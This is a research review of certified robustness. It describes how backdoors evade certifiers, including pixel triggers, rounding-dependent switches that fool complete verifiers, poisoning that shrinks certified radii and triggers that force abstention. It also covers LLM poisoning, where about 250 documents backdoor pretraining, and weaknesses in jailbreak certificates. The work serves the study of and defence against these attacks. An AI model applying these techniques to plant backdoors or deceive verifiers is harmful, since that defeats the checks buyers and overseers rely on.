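A certificate covers a stated class of attacks on the mathematical function that a network defines. A certified system can still fail if an attacker makes a change outside that class, or if the computer running the network doesn't compute that function exactly. Attackers can also target the certifier by weakening the guarantees it can give or making it abstain. For large language models, certificates so far cover only limited edits to a text or limited poisoning of the fine-tuning data.

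### Triggers outside the certified class

Many published triggers are far larger than the changes that certificates allow. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz put a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the dark corner of images of handwritten digits. They certified their networks against changes of 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel, but the square changes its pixels by 1, the full brightness range.

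The size of the gap depends on how one measures the change. The table compares white squares in a dark corner of an MNIST digit with limits used in certification experiments on MNIST. The per-pixel limit comes from the tests of RABBit, the number of altered pixels from FocusBranch, and the patch size from Pham and Sun's verifier. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) measured the Euclidean radii in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* These radii are averages for the digit 8 in smoothed networks trained on clean data.

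| Measure | Certified limit | One pixel | 3 × 3 square | 4 × 4 square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Altered pixels, anywhere in the picture | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| Patch size | 3 × 3 | 1 × 1 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |

A certificate in one norm may also give little protection in another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the conversion in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker can change all of them, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.5/√3072 each, which is about 0.009, or just over two brightness steps.

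Even a faint trigger can fall outside a certificate if it depends on the input. Suppose an attacker blends 2% of a fixed picture t into every input x. The change is 0.02(t − x), which never exceeds 0.02 per pixel but differs from one input to the next. A sample-wise certificate at 0.02 covers this trigger, but a shared-perturbation certificate at 0.02 does not, because it applies only when the attacker adds the same numbers to every input.

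Everyday objects are even harder to describe as perturbations. Lorenz and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which the trigger was a pair of special glasses. Given a photograph of someone wearing the glasses, a verifier can prove only that small changes to the photograph won't change its label, which may already be the one the attacker chose.

### Certificates for wrong labels

In one experiment, Lorenz and colleagues poisoned the training data of networks that used certified training, and the networks' average accuracy on triggered digits fell to 8.8%. At a limit of 0.05 per pixel, the certifier still certified 93.6% of the predictions on these digits, so many of its certificates were for wrong labels.

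Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change, whether or not the label is correct, so it does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. An attacker can also use the certificate to learn where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing it only to trusted users.

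A certificate for an incoming picture can be useful even if the picture has been tampered with. Suppose an attacker turns a clean picture x into x′ with a change of size at most ε, and the verifier certifies x′ with radius ε. Then x is within the certified radius of x′, so the network gives both the same label. If it classifies x correctly, it also classifies x′ correctly. This reasoning fails if the attacker exceeds ε, because a larger change can move the picture well inside a region with the wrong label. Mehra and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that made a robust classifier mislabel an input and certify the wrong label. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether ε is a realistic limit on the attacker.

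Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a partial guarantee is still an improvement. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections. The second is that certification research is for experts, who understand its limits. They reply that non-experts will also rely on the results. They support these predictions about people's behavior mainly with parallels from privacy research, not with studies of people using certified models.

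### Rounding errors

A verifier normally analyses a network as if the network's arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In an honestly trained network, such errors are usually tiny and matter only when a margin is close to zero. But a malicious supplier can design a unit that switches on or off depending on how the computer rounds.

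Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used such a switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network. When the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network gave every digit the next digit's label. The verifier, MIPVerify, translates the network into a mixed-integer program and is complete in theory. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel allowed, an attacker could cause errors on 100% of test pictures, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the backdoor.

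Zombori and colleagues propose adding a very small random change to every weight before verification. Changes of one part in a billion left accuracy at 98.11% and did not affect the verifier's results for the clean network. In the backdoored network, they disrupt the exact cancellation that the switch needs. About half the time, this turns the backdoor off permanently. In the other half, the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and in one such network it did so on 98.3% of test pictures. The buyer can repeat the check with new random changes, or use the altered network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get around this defence.

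In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors that respond to the computing environment instead of the input. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of digits correctly using 64-bit numbers and 0.11% using 32-bit numbers. Another network's accuracy depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. In one setup on a graphics processor, it was 0.11% when the network received one picture at a time and 98.11% when it received ten.

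All ten verifier configurations tested, including three of β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method used in α,β-CROWN, missed a backdoor that activated at a numerical precision the verifier did not use. Of three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all ten configurations caught the first, four caught the second and none caught the third. The third did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so the precision result is stronger evidence of a practical threat.

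Szász and colleagues offer no ready solution, but they suggest running the network in an environment that always performs the same operations in the same order, and having the verifier reproduce its order, precision and rounding exactly. Interval bounds would then contain the network's real output. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits. Covering every possible order of addition would be much harder, and they suspect finding the worst order is NP-hard.

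The results weaken the case for relying on a verifier to check a network bought from an untrusted supplier. The certificate applies only to the network as the verifier models it, so the buyer also has to control how the network runs.

### Poisoning that shrinks the certified radius

An attacker can also make the network less robust without interfering with the certifier. Mehra and colleagues did this to networks that used randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, they altered the training images of one class by at most 0.03 per pixel and kept the labels correct. They chose the changes to reduce that class's average certified radius after training.

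Poison designed for ordinary training had little effect on these networks. It reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but a network trained on noisy pictures only went from 88.8% to 88.4%. Poison designed for smoothed networks was much more effective. These are the results for ships in CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.25:

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
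|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER (trains for a large radius) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv (adds adversarial training) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy here counts every correct prediction with a radius above zero. The smaller certificates reflected a real loss of robustness. For the first method, the average Euclidean change that an attack needed fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The poison also worked when the defender used a training method the attacker had not expected. Mehra and colleagues did not test ImageNet, because optimising the poison would have taken too much computation.

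### Triggers that make the certifier abstain

Some systems try to certify each prediction as they make it, and when they can't, they send the input to a fallback such as a simpler program or a person. Lorenz and colleagues designed backdoors to overload the fallback. Their trigger makes the network's margins too small for the system to certify its predictions, whatever label the network gives.

In one experiment, researchers poisoned 1% of the MNIST training data for a network with certified training. For perturbations of up to 0.02 per pixel, the certifier certified 97.2% of the network's predictions on clean digits, the same as without the attack, but only 33.8% on digits with the backdoor trigger. When the attacker controlled the whole training process, the figure for triggered digits was 14.6%. Across all experiments with different datasets, networks and certifiers, the largest drop was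 95 percentage points.

If every input carried the trigger, the 1% poisoning attack would raise the share of inputs sent to the fallback from about 3% to 66%. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. In one of their examples, an app store sends uncertified apps to human reviewers, and a trigger hidden in a popular code library sends many harmless apps to review at once. The researchers adapted existing backdoor defences to this attack and found little or no benefit.

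The system fails because it can certify too few answers to be useful, even though the attack doesn't break any certificate. Measuring certified accuracy before deployment would not reveal this problem, because the test pictures have no trigger.

### What certificates for language models cover

Randomised smoothing can in principle handle a model of any size, but it usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). This is impractical for large models that process images and text. The paper studies how the certified radius depends on the number of copies, and uses a classifier to sort the model's free-form answers into classes so that it can take a majority vote. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certificates are best suited to single components, such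 as the image encoder. Certifying how a whole model generates text and follows instructions remains difficult.

For text, most certificates limit the number of edits. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, consider an attacker who replaces up to d of the n words in an input. Their method repeatedly keeps s random words, replaces the others with similar words and takes a majority vote. An attacker can influence only the votes that include a changed word. Their share is

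Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2γΔ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how reliably the replacements preserve the meaning.

Suppose n = 20, s = 5 and γ = 1. Certifying a prediction against one changed word requires a lead of 50 percentage points, and certifying it against two requires about 89. Three would require more than 100, so no certificate is possible. A smaller γ allows more changes, but only if the defender can justify that value for every attack. Also, the certificate applies to the text after a language model has removed the less important words, so an attacker might be able to influence what the model removes. The guarantee does not cover inserted or deleted words.

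Two certificates against jailbreaks have weaknesses of their own:

- *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts edited tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. It also votes over random selections, but its printed condition is too weak. If P is the chance that a selection contains no edited token, the paper asks for a lead above 1 − 2P, whereas the worst case requires 2 − 2P. With one edit among 20 tokens and five kept, P is 0.75, so the printed condition would certify every prediction. The edit can in fact overturn any lead below 50 points.
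- SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the responses. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds and assumes instead that the jailbreak fails with high probability. The new bounds use measured success rates for two known kinds of attack, so a new kind of attack could invalidate them.

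*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors that an attacker plants during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The user downloads the model and fine-tunes it to classify text, without access to the poisoned data. The certificate covers triggers that insert, delete, replace or swap a limited share of the tokens. To obtain it, the user limits the size of the weights, adds noise to the layers nearest the output, and takes a vote among noisy copies. The method also searches each input for passages that might contain a trigger and randomises them more heavily. It covers a wider range of triggers than CluCERT, but its guarantee applies to a class label, not to generated text.

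Ghitu and Wicker's certificates do cover generated text, but they protect against a limited amount of poisoned fine-tuning data rather than edits to the prompt. Besides the tool-calling experiment described earlier, they used votes among 20 models trained on human preferences. Against nine poisoned examples, a run-off vote guaranteed that the first token of the answer would stay the same for 42% to 62% of prompts. Preventing one particular harmful answer was easier. On average, nine poisoned examples could force at most the first eight or nine tokens of it. They also poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published backdoor attack. Voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, although this much poisoning was far beyond the certified limit.

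### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents a pretraining attack needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

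In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. More complex behaviour might also require more poisoned documents, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

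The median budget of 249 examples in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment is close to 250, but it applies to fine-tuning rather than pretraining. All 500 of their models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could reach every model in the vote. For fine-tuning, 249 is a substantial budget, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack that needed only 100 poisoned examples. The 20-model votes could tolerate only nine, far fewer than that attack used.

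A vote tolerates at most half as many changes as there are models voting, so tolerating 250 inserted pretraining documents would require at least 500 separately pretrained models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model among them would give each 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.
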